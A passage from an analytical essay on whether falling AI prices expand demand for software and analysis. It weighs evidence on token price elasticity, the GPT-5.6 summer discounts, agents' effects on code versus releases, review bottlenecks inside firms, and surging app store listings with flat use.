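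Human review may also have been less thorough than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests and finds that 62 per cent of approvals came without comment. In team repositories, about a third of changes were merged without approval. A reviewer can read carefully without commenting, and Reviewsaur sells its own review product. Still, an agent doesn't have to be very good to replace people who approve changes at a glance.

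At Anthropic, the number of merges overwhelmed the system that tracks every change to the company's code, so a team of seven built a replacement, Scion, and moved the company onto it in five months. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, estimates that this was four years' work and concludes that agents are now changing how engineers build large systems that a whole company depends on. Less than a year earlier, Jayatillake had said that engineers were safe in complex systems, after an agent translated a database into another programming language and left most of its tests failing.

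If the same seven people would otherwise have needed four years, they worked almost ten times as fast. Under the three-layer account, removing execution would cut only a third of the work and make a team at most one and a half times as fast. The agents must therefore have shortened the deciding or the delivering as well, or execution must have been much more than a third of this project. However, Newman's four years is an outsider's estimate, and the case is favourable because the team was building for its own colleagues and replacing a system whose purpose everyone already understood, so there was less to decide than usual. Seven engineers still ran the project, and Anthropic writes, in a passage Bennison links to, that engineers are "no less valuable" even though everyone on the team now rates Claude as the better coder.

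However, organisations that automate review mostly keep people on the risky changes. As of December 2026, Lamb knew of no valuable production system that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. Osmani uses agents to sort through the pull requests on his own projects (*Agentic Code Review*, 2026), but he argues in *Own the Outer Loop* (2026) that more powerful models make human accountability more important, since somebody has to be able to explain what changed and why it was safe. Narayanan qualifies his own view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying that the framework behind it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

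So far, Voss's forecast is therefore holding up for routine changes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for changes that could do serious damage. Demand for engineers will depend partly on how much of the new software falls into each group, and on whether agents become trustworthy enough to handle some of the riskier changes.

Levie's expansion argument, the case for machines doing the extra work and the three-layer account part on six questions of fact:

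1. When AI gets cheaper, do buyers respond strongly enough to raise their total spending on software and analysis?
2. Does the extra code become software that people use?
3. Do more pilots reach production, or do cheap trials mostly lead to more trials?
4. Do organisations ask more questions of their data, and do the answers change what they decide?
5. Does demand grow by enough to make up for the human work that AI removes from each project?
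6. Have jobs in software and analysis so far grown, shrunk or passed to different people?

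## How strongly buyers respond when AI gets cheaper

Token sellers publish their prices and meter every sale, so the market for AI models is the easiest place to see how buyers respond when a price falls. Levie and his critics disagree about the demand for finished software and analysis, which is harder to observe. Token sales are only indirect evidence of that demand, because a buyer who uses more of a cheaper model may be starting a new project, using more tokens on an old one, or switching from another seller.

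### Comparing sellers of the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of records. One is from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through a single account. The other is from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and covers business customers from July 2023 to June 2025. The Azure records help answer questions such as how many models a typical firm uses, but the estimates of price response come from OpenRouter alone.

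*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared use across models. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This figure is a poor guide to what would happen if a good model became cheaper, because many of the cheap models were weak and better models tend to attract more use.

Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying open models, which anyone with the right hardware can run. Several companies may sell the same model at different prices, so a buyer who picks the cheaper seller still gets the same model. The data had 32,539 observations, each giving one seller's price and token sales for one model on one day. The researchers adjusted every estimate for the seller's speed, response delay and maximum length of text accepted.

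When the researchers compared all models and sellers on the same day, they found an elasticity of 0.55, which they consider biased because it mixes good models with bad ones. Comparing sellers of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for each seller's lasting advantages and daily changes in a model's popularity, so it relies on sellers changing their prices relative to one another. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Because that range includes 1, it is unclear whether a price cut raises revenue even for a single seller.

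The elasticity for the whole market must be lower than for a single seller. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and now sells 112 million, in line with an elasticity of 1.11. If 8 million of the extra tokens are sales taken from the other nine companies, only 4 million are new. When all ten cut their prices by 10 per cent, none can take customers from the others, so each gains only the 4 million new tokens. Total sales rise by 4 per cent, and the elasticity is about 0.4. The split between 8 million and 4 million is invented, but any switching between companies makes the market's elasticity lower than a single seller's.

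The elasticity for a single seller is only 1.11, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is probably below one and that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. Even 1.11 may overstate how strongly people respond to price, because many OpenRouter customers let its software choose a seller, partly on price, and some of the measured response may come from the software. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young technology firms, and almost half of recent tokens went to programming.

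The paper does not settle how buyers respond in the long run. Its method captures what happens within days of a price change, while a company may take a year to decide that AI is now cheap enough to process its insurance claims. According to the paper, steady yearly price falls could still lead to much more use, which would fit the enormous growth in tokens. Levie expects companies to need a decade to reorganise their information, so a low short-run elasticity is only weak evidence against him.

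Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Sida Peng of Microsoft called these estimates preliminary in 2025. In 2026 the first three published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* without Peng or the Azure data. Its abstract keeps the findings on prices and competition but no longer mentions elasticity.

### Better models at the same price

Another result in the working paper makes token counts hard to interpret. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Yet during 2025, the average price OpenRouter customers paid per million tokens stayed near $1 for text they sent and ranged from about $2 to $4 for text they received.

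The average stayed flat because customers kept moving to better models. In January 2025, half of all tokens came from models scoring 0.30 or less on a combined set of benchmarks. By the end of the year, that midpoint had risen to 0.44. Firms "are not simply buying the same intelligence more cheaply", according to a passage from the 2026 version quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

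For example, a firm that paid $1 per million tokens in January for passable contract summaries might have found the same quality for ten cents by December. If it instead kept paying $1 for a model that also flags missing clauses, it would be spending all of the potential saving on quality. A statistician looking at tokens would see no response, because the firm's token count and average price would be unchanged.

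Not everyone buys the best model available. At the end of 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower, while the leading model scored above 0.7, and people who wanted translations accepted much weaker ones. Sellers also affect how fast savings reach buyers (pass-through). Weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models. Buyers of closed models mostly gained when a company launched a better model at the old one's price.

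### Falling average prices in 2026

The average price that businesses on Ramp's corporate spending platform paid for AI fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing simpler models. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September, and the top 1 per cent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

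Total spending nevertheless rose over the year. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares the week of 5 January with the week of 16 November. The average price per token fell by 83 per cent, while OpenRouter's customers bought 44 times as many paid tokens and spent 7.6 times as much. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) describes a similar pattern among Ramp's customers, whose token use rose 11.1-fold and whose spending rose 4.7-fold.

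If the falling price had caused all of OpenRouter's growth, the elasticity would be about 2.2, far above the threshold of one. But models also improved, new customers arrived, and agents used more tokens than chatbots had. Suppose these changes alone would have raised token use tenfold at January's prices. The lower price would then account for only the remaining 4.4-fold increase, and the elasticity would be about 0.8. Nobody knows how much token use would have grown at constant prices, and whether the elasticity is above one depends on that figure.

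In June, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Torsten Slok of Apollo that AI spending is "Jevons paradox in action". His evidence was that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, while token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. He too left out other causes of growth, and he compared a few months of spending with three years of prices.

More recent figures give less support to the expansion argument. EconoTimes reports that a measure of price elasticity on OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39 per cent but spending did not grow. If better models and new customers were still adding to demand in those weeks, the elasticity due to price alone must have been below one. Four weeks on one platform is limited evidence, but Dubach (2026) reaches a similar view from different evidence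 in *Jevons Paradox in AI*. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, and Dubach argues that prices have fallen almost as fast, so cheaper tokens do not by themselves bring in more revenue.

Spending is also an imperfect guide to the use of computing. A price war can cut what sellers earn per token without changing how much computing each token needs. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, moved in opposite directions during 2026, so GPU rents rose as tokens got cheaper. Demand for computing seems to have outgrown supply, which is what a Jevons effect on computing would look like. But training new models also takes up many of these chips, so we can't tell from GPU rents how much of the extra demand came from buyers responding to cheaper tokens.

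### OpenAI's summer discounts

A large, sudden price cut makes it easier to separate the effect of price from everything else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made such a cut to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, the mid-range Terra and the small, cheap Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened on its marketplace.

From 27 July to 14 August, customers who bought Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The half-price offer applied to the reduced list prices, so for the rest of the offer these customers paid 60 per cent less than the original price for Terra and 90 per cent less for Luna. The most powerful model, Sol, stayed at full price.

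| Model | Price from 30 July, compared with launch | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times |

The spending figures are slightly too low because they apply the deeper discounts to the whole period. If customers had used the same number of tokens every day, including the first three days, spending on both models would have reached about 2.3 times its old level. For Luna, the true figure was probably closer to 1.4 times, since most of the growth probably came after the price fell by 90 per cent.

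Spending on both models rose, so their individual elasticities were above one. The models' recent launch doesn't seem to explain the increases. New models often gain users quickly, and OpenAI had launched all three on 9 July, less than three weeks before the discounts, but Sol's use hardly changed until its own half-price offer began on 17 August, when it jumped. Stockpiling can't explain the increases either, because customers can't store or resell tokens, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out. But they can bring work forward, for example by sorting ten years of old customer emails while the model is cheap.

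The discounts had a large effect on Terra and Luna, but the market didn't necessarily grow by the same amount. The two models' combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of other OpenAI models by 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. If a company moves its customer-service bot from a rival's model to Luna, Luna's token count rises even though the company is doing no more work.

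Market shares on OpenRouter can't show how common such switching was, because a model's share can fall even when its sales don't. Suppose the marketplace handled 1,000 tokens, seven of them from Terra and Luna. If those two grew to 84 tokens and nothing else changed, their share would rise from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent and every other model's share would fall. Most other companies' token sales on OpenRouter rose during the discounts, but Anthropic's fell, as did those of OpenAI's other models, which suggests that some customers switched. Firms that normally buy from OpenAI directly also had a reason to move to OpenRouter for the half-price offer, which would raise OpenRouter's totals without raising overall demand. The discounts are therefore good evidence that buyers choose between models on price, but much weaker evidence about how much extra AI they want.

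OpenRouter then tracked customers for six days after the half-price offer ended. Of the more than 100,000 who had used Terra or Luna during the offer, about 32 per cent were still using them and 18 per cent were using them at least as heavily as before. Daily tokens rose to 1.38 times their level during the discounts, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. OpenAI's own price cuts remained in place, so Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at launch. But use rose even though both models had just doubled in price, so over such a short period a few large customers' plans can outweigh the effect of price.

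### From tokens to finished projects

Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity of demand for tokens would not give the elasticity of demand for software, partly because the price of a token is not the price of a task. Willison notes that Google charges the same price per token for two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, but says Argon needs fewer tokens per turn. OpenAI doubled its list prices between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) found that customers who switched paid only 49 to 92 per cent more, partly because the newer model wrote shorter answers to long requests. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens.

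Requests have also been getting longer. *State of AI* reports that the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens of input to more than 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 tokens to 400. Token use would have almost quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed the same. Some of the longer requests may produce much better software, but they don't represent additional projects.

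Suppose a project needs $500 of tokens and $9,500 of people's time. If token prices fall by 80 per cent, the whole project becomes only 4 per cent cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.5, a firm would then take on about 6 per cent more projects. If each project still used the same number of tokens, the firm's token bill would fall by almost 80 per cent. Token sales have grown much faster than this example predicts, so much of the growth must have come from new users, from heavier use within each project, or from tokens replacing people's time.

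Economists have a standard formula for the demand for one ingredient of a product, which applies when competition keeps the product's price in line with its cost:

elasticity for tokens = s × e + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is the share of tokens in the full cost, e is the elasticity of demand for finished projects, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tokens can replace the other ingredients. Suppose tokens are a tenth of the cost and economists find that the elasticity of demand for tokens is 1.1. Demand for projects might then respond strongly to price (e = 2, σ = 1). It might also respond very weakly (e = 0.2, σ = 1.2), with firms mostly using AI to replace people on the projects they already had. Token sales alone therefore can't show whether Levie is right or the critics who expect machines to do the work. The elasticity needed to keep people employed requires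 a separate calculation.

Token prices now matter a great deal to the heaviest users, with Ramp's top 1 per cent of firms spending about $7,200 per employee per month on AI. Most organisations face larger obstacles than token prices. In another passage from the 2026 version, quoted in the newsletter post *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues separate the cost of using AI from the cost of reorganising work around it. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis has to redesign its clinical routines, get regulatory approval, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and these costs don't fall when OpenAI cuts the price of Luna.

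National accounts count software as investment, but they may not show how demand for it changes when AI makes it cheaper. They usually value the programs a company writes for itself at what they cost to make. If AI halves the cost of an in-house program, recorded investment in it halves too, even though the company gets the same program. Statistical agencies estimate the quantity of software by dividing spending by a price index. If an agency bases that index on programmers' wages, the index won't fall when each programmer gets more done, so the figures will show a drop in the quantity of software even though the company has as much as before. The figures are also unlikely to include a script that a clerk makes in seven minutes.

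Rising software investment would therefore show that firms were spending more, as an elasticity above one predicts when prices fall, but not that lower prices were the reason. Demirer and colleagues could come closer to isolating the effect of price because several companies sold the same model. Custom software offers few comparisons like this, since each firm's program is different and a single supplier or the firm's own staff usually builds it.

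## Does the extra code become software that people use?

Custom software is hard to price, but programmers leave detailed records of how they make it, many of them on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Each project has its own repository, which holds the code and its history. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits for review in a pull request. When a version is ready for users, someone packages and numbers it as a release.

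The wholesaler's invoice program could stall at any of these points. An agent might write a draft that nobody finishes checking, or the manager might approve a version that never reaches the clerks' computers. Even after a release, the clerks might keep matching invoices by hand because they trust their own method more. The expansion argument depends on the clerks using the extra code, because otherwise the firm gains nothing from it.

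### From code to release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to shipping it, across three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which reached developers in 2022, suggests the next piece of code as they type. Supervised agents such as Claude Code arrived in early 2025, and they edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Within months, developers could also hand a task to an independent agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, and get back a finished pull request.

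The researchers matched each developer who took up a tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how their weekly output changed. They chose matches from a year earlier because many developers who showed no public sign of using AI in 2025 were probably using it in private. Most people had a burst of activity when they first tried a tool, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

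| Rise after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Independent agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
| All three, added up | about 1,630% | about 180% | about 150% | about 50% | about 30% |

The gains mostly shrink from left to right. Developers with all three kinds of tool would make 180 per cent more commits, but work on only 50 per cent more projects and publish 30 per cent more releases. "Projects" here means the repositories a developer worked on in a given week, including old ones. The bottom row is a sum of separate estimates. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures from people who started in 2025. The researchers did not observe any one group making all three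 gains.

The percentages overstate the growth in total output, because they count each developer equally and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, more than tripled their output. The most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, raised theirs by 62 per cent. Weighting each quarter by its usual output gives a rise of about 70 per cent in total commits, rather than 109 per cent.

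A developer about to start a big project might both try a new tool and write more code, which would make the tool look better than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. New users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23 per cent more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. Both effects are far smaller than the 109 per cent for supervised agents. The gain among the earliest users of Claude Code also grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, and enthusiasm at the time of adoption can't explain that later growth.

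The line counts are less reliable than the other columns, because agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same job. The commit counts are more reliable, because the number of lines per commit did not fall, as it would have if developers had split the same work into smaller commits.

The release estimates are the weakest part of the study. Few developers publish releases, and the researchers had to leave out anyone who had not published one in the weeks before adoption. The effect also varied widely between products, from 29 per cent for users of Claude Code to close to zero for users of Codex and of GitHub's own supervised agent. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells coding tools, supplied some of the data, and Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them are paid research consultants to the company. But the finding that most of the gain disappears before release would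 not help Microsoft sell those tools.

*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the effect on coding itself. It used software to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers. AI was writing about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, but this had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent, with no measurable gain for early-career developers. The estimate is probably lower partly because it reflects average AI use across many developers, while Demirer and colleagues measured what happened after someone took up a particular tool.

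### Why more code raises output so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the work from the stage before with new effort. For example, a merged change needs both code and review. The result again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between extra code and human effort. If σ is zero, code and review have to come in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. If σ is one or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of review.

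When the amount of code rises by a factor A and everyone's effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output rises by this factor:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the weight on code. If θ is 0.5, the first one per cent increase in code raises output by half a per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

With a single review stage and equal weights on code and review, doubling the code raises output by about 21 per cent, since (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21.

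| Code | Review effort | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 21% |
| 10 times | unchanged | 26% |
| unlimited | unchanged | 26% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 68% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 100% |

Doubling the team's code produces a gain of 21 per cent, and even unlimited further code would add only five percentage points. Increasing code review by half as well would raise the gain to 68 per cent. A manager with this team would do better to pay for more of reviewers' time than for more tokens.

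The researchers estimated σ and θ by finding the values that best reproduced how autocomplete's gains shrank from stage to stage, assuming the same values at every stage. They used autocomplete alone because it helps only with writing lines, so any gain at later stages must have come from the extra code. The best fit had a θ of 0.75, which gives code more weight than the equal weights above. But a release lies five stages beyond a line of code, and part of the gain is lost at each stage. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.4 per cent. The model predicts a 9.1 per cent rise from autocomplete, which is nearly all that writing code faster could achieve.

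Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that ceiling. Under the model, they can't have done this by writing code alone and must also have helped at later stages, for instance by assembling changes across several files and summarising them for the reviewer. In Narayanan and Kapoor's three-layer account of software work, agents had started to help with delivery as well as execution.

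Two fitted numbers are weak evidence for a general law. The formula also holds human effort fixed, whereas a real team with a pile of unreviewed code can move people from writing to reviewing. The 26 per cent limit therefore applies only to a given amount of review. The limit would rise if agents wrote cleaner code, because each change would take less time to check. If agents could also review reliably, as several companies hope, review would no longer limit output, although testing or deciding what to release might. A higher σ would raise the limit too. With σ at 0.5, unlimited code would double the output of the equal-weight stage.

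DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a newsletter for engineering managers, asks whether the losses between code and release reflect a fundamental limit of software engineering or organisations that haven't yet adapted to agents. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as tools improve, because each generation of tools in their study reached further along the path to release than the one before.

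### Review queues inside companies

Public repositories contain a lot of hobby and volunteer work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied companies instead, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The 4 August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as commits, calendar entries and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

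The firms started using AI coding tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. If one firm starts in March and a similar one in September, the later firm's results between those months suggest how the earlier firm would have done without AI. The method assumes that firms which approve new tools quickly would otherwise have developed like slower ones. Chen and Stratton consider this assumption plausible, but it would be wrong if the quick firms were already growing faster.

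Assistants had little effect on coding output. Lines of code rose by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that the firms had marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. A task counts as resolved once its code is in production. They also counted larger units of work, such as complete features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The task count would understate growth if firms had begun to define bigger tasks, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task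 and found that the average predicted time had not changed.

Much of the extra code was waiting for review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Agents therefore gave reviewers more changes to check, and those changes needed more attention.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton also estimated changes in employment, and found no significant change in either a firm's total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, or its engineers, counted from activity on Jellyfish. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent in engineers, so a typical firm with 100 engineers could have lost a dozen without the study detecting it. The estimate for total staff is more precise but less useful here, since a firm can cut many engineers while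 hardly changing its overall headcount.

On 14 November the researchers revised the paper with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results, in which agents raised lines of code by 44 per cent, pull requests by 35.7 per cent and resolved tasks by 13.7 per cent. Chen and Stratton call the last result statistically borderline, but it is higher than the 12 per cent maximum in the August version. The higher figure may mean that better agents are getting more work through to production, or it may come from the different set of firms.

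The time from opening a pull request to approving it was 56.1 per cent longer than before firms adopted agents, and changes waited longer for a reviewer and took longer to read. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into coding fell by 22.7 per cent while the labour going into review rose by 43.4 per cent, a shift that the fixed-effort model leaves out. Although 79.1 per cent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. New recruits can't quickly take over this work, because 82.8 per cent of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code.

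This queue is also some evidence against Schmidt's claim that companies are short of ideas rather than developers. If firms had run out of things to build, they would have had little reason to put 43 per cent more labour into reviewing changes. They probably wanted at least some of the extra work and couldn't finish it fast enough, though an engineer with a cheap agent can also fill a queue with changes of little value.

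The two studies' estimates differ far more for code than for finished work. In the GitHub study, supervised agents raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. In the revised company study, agents raised lines of code by 44 per cent and resolved tasks by 14 per cent. Releases and resolved tasks are different measures, so the similarity may be partly luck. But finished work is closer to what a buyer pays for, and the code figures depend heavily on who counts as a user and how verbose the agents' code is.

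The cost of software to buyers has therefore fallen by less than the coding figures suggest. If the same staff produce 44 per cent more code, labour per line falls by 31 per cent. If they complete 13.7 per cent more tasks, labour per task falls by only 12 per cent, and the firm also has to pay for the agents. Finished software has not become much cheaper at these companies, so they do not yet offer much of a test of whether cheaper software increases demand.

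Commenting on an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that the count may have missed some of the gain. Engineers with time to spare may test more thoroughly or tidy up old code, and cautious firms may give agents bug fixes rather than important new features. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring this kind of work, so it benefits if managers worry about it. Still, better testing could have saved the firms money without increasing the number of resolved tasks.

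Chen and Stratton also simulate output to 2031. If reviewing keeps improving at its present pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding has, output rises by 341.4 per cent. No one can check these model projections yet, but the difference between them gives firms a strong reason to automate review.

Woodruff worries that some companies will shorten the review queue by approving changes that nobody understands, and a manager's dashboard would not show the difference. So far he sees no sign of this at the firms in the study, where bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. But he adds that these firms pay for engineering analytics, so they are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures.

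### More apps, but no more use

Outside companies, the clearest sign of extra software is in app stores. According to Sensor Tower, a research firm whose counts were reported by The Information, the number of new apps in Apple's App Store each year fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 per cent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. By the end of June the total for 2026 was almost 560,000, according to TechSpot (2026), so developers published over 300,000 in the second quarter. At that rate the year's total would pass one million, above the record of 890,000 set in 2016.

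Downloads from Apple's App Store have grown more slowly. TechSpot reports that they rose by 3 per cent in 2025 and by 2 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Demirer and colleagues examined new listings in four software marketplaces. New listings rose sharply in the App Store and in Google's store for Chrome browser extensions. In the Google Play Store, a long decline turned into a modest recovery. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no comparable increase.

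For Apple's store, Google Play and Chrome, the researchers added up how much each month's new apps were used over the next three months. They counted ratings for Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads, and installations for the other two. The totals stayed flat for Apple and Google Play, and Chrome's kept falling, as it had before agents arrived. If the extra apps had found users, the totals should have grown along with the number of apps.

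Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps had hardly any users, so they reject the possibility that people benefited by switching to new apps that suited them better while the total stayed flat. In Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. For Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

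The number of successful apps probably still rose, because the total number of apps grew faster than the share of successful ones fell. If those shares apply to Sensor Tower's counts, about 27,000 of the iPhone apps published in the first quarter of 2025 reached ten ratings, compared with about 33,000 of those published a year later. This is a rough calculation from two sources that don't match exactly, but it resembles the pattern Goedecke found in smaller directories, where the number of modest successes rose but the number of big ones did not. Some users may well have found an app that suits them better, even though most of the new apps attracted almost no users.

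### Poor apps or slow discovery

Low quality is one explanation for the unused apps. Demirer and colleagues point out that making a good app also requires testing it, polishing it and responding to what users want. When publishing was harder, people with weak ideas or no patience for this work mostly stayed away. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience and describes complaints about clones of established apps and apps that don't do what they advertise.

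Some evidence suggests that the code itself is no worse than that of other small projects. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators described them as "vibe-coded". They found automated tests in 52.8 per cent, close to the 57.0 per cent in a random sample of similar projects. Among popular projects, the share was about 90 per cent. For vibe-coded projects started in October and November 2026, it had reached 72.2 per cent. However, a project's tests may check very little, and the study included only projects with at least five stars from other users, so it left out those that attracted little or no interest.

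The other explanation is that good new apps take time to find users. People discover apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and none of these expands just because developers publish more. If twice as many apps compete for the same attention, the average app gets less of it even if quality hasn't changed. Three months is also a short time to judge a product, and most developers need several rounds of feedback to improve one.

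Demirer and colleagues say their data can't show whether the apps go unused because they are poor or because people haven't discovered them. Later data on the same apps would help. If discovery is the problem, apps from 2025 should gain users as word spreads, whereas poor apps should stay unused. Many of the 2025 apps had been on sale for a year by the first half of 2026, but Apple's downloads grew by 2 per cent in that period, which gives no sign of a large rise in their use. However, established apps account for most downloads and could hide growth among newer ones. The complaints and the falling share of apps with even ten ratings make low quality the more likely explanation for most of the unused apps, while slow discovery probably matters for the better ones.

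Some apps also have few users by design. If one of Schmidt's coaches makes an app for eight clients, it counts as a failure in these figures even if all eight open it every day.

App stores are an unusually hard test of the expansion argument. Many phone apps were already free, so lower development costs could not make them cheaper for users. Using an app mainly takes time, and AI that writes code doesn't give users more of it.

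### Software made for one organisation

Most of the growth Levie expects is in software that never appears in an app store. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out business software made for internal use, and public GitHub projects include almost none of it. The researchers could check how well public activity represented developers who used GitHub's independent agent. In November 2025, their method identified 24.2 per cent of those developers and captured 72.9 per cent of the identified developers' use of the agent, so it missed about three-quarters of the agent's users entirely.

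The revised company study partly fills the gap because it tracks private code into production at 655 firms. A resolved task in that study means that a change is live, but not that anyone finds it useful. These firms have professional engineering teams and pay for a service to monitor them, so they are existing producers doing more work. The new buyers in Levie's argument have no engineers, no Jira account and often no repository. Someone who asks an agent for a script and keeps it on a laptop won't appear in either study. The developer survey that Malo and colleagues cite covers internal tools, but it measured how many people make them, not how many tools they make or how often anyone runs them.

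Slow discovery is also hardly an obstacle for internal software, because the person who asks for a program is usually the one who will use it. When the wholesaler's manager commissions the invoice program, the clerks don't have to find it among a million others, and three regular users would make it a success. The disappointing app store figures are therefore weak evidence about internal tools.

The review bottleneck probably carries over to small firms much better, and they may find it harder to deal with. At the firms in the Jellyfish data, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. Nobody at the wholesaler knows the code, because an agent wrote all of it. The clerks can check whether the program matches last month's invoices correctly, but they may not notice that it also gives every employee access to the suppliers' bank details. The manager can hire someone to review the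 code, which adds back some of the cost that AI removed, or keep the program as an experiment and leave the clerks to match the real invoices.

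## Do more pilots become systems in regular use?

To move its invoice program from pilot to regular use, the wholesaler has to connect it to the live accounts, control who can see the data, decide which answer to accept when the program's differs from a clerk's, and maintain the program. The manager could ignore all of this while making the draft.

If firms rarely get past the pilot stage, cheap AI will give them many demonstrations but change little about how they work. The argument that cheaper AI work increases demand for software and analysis depends on a fair number of pilots going into regular use.

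### What a pilot leaves out

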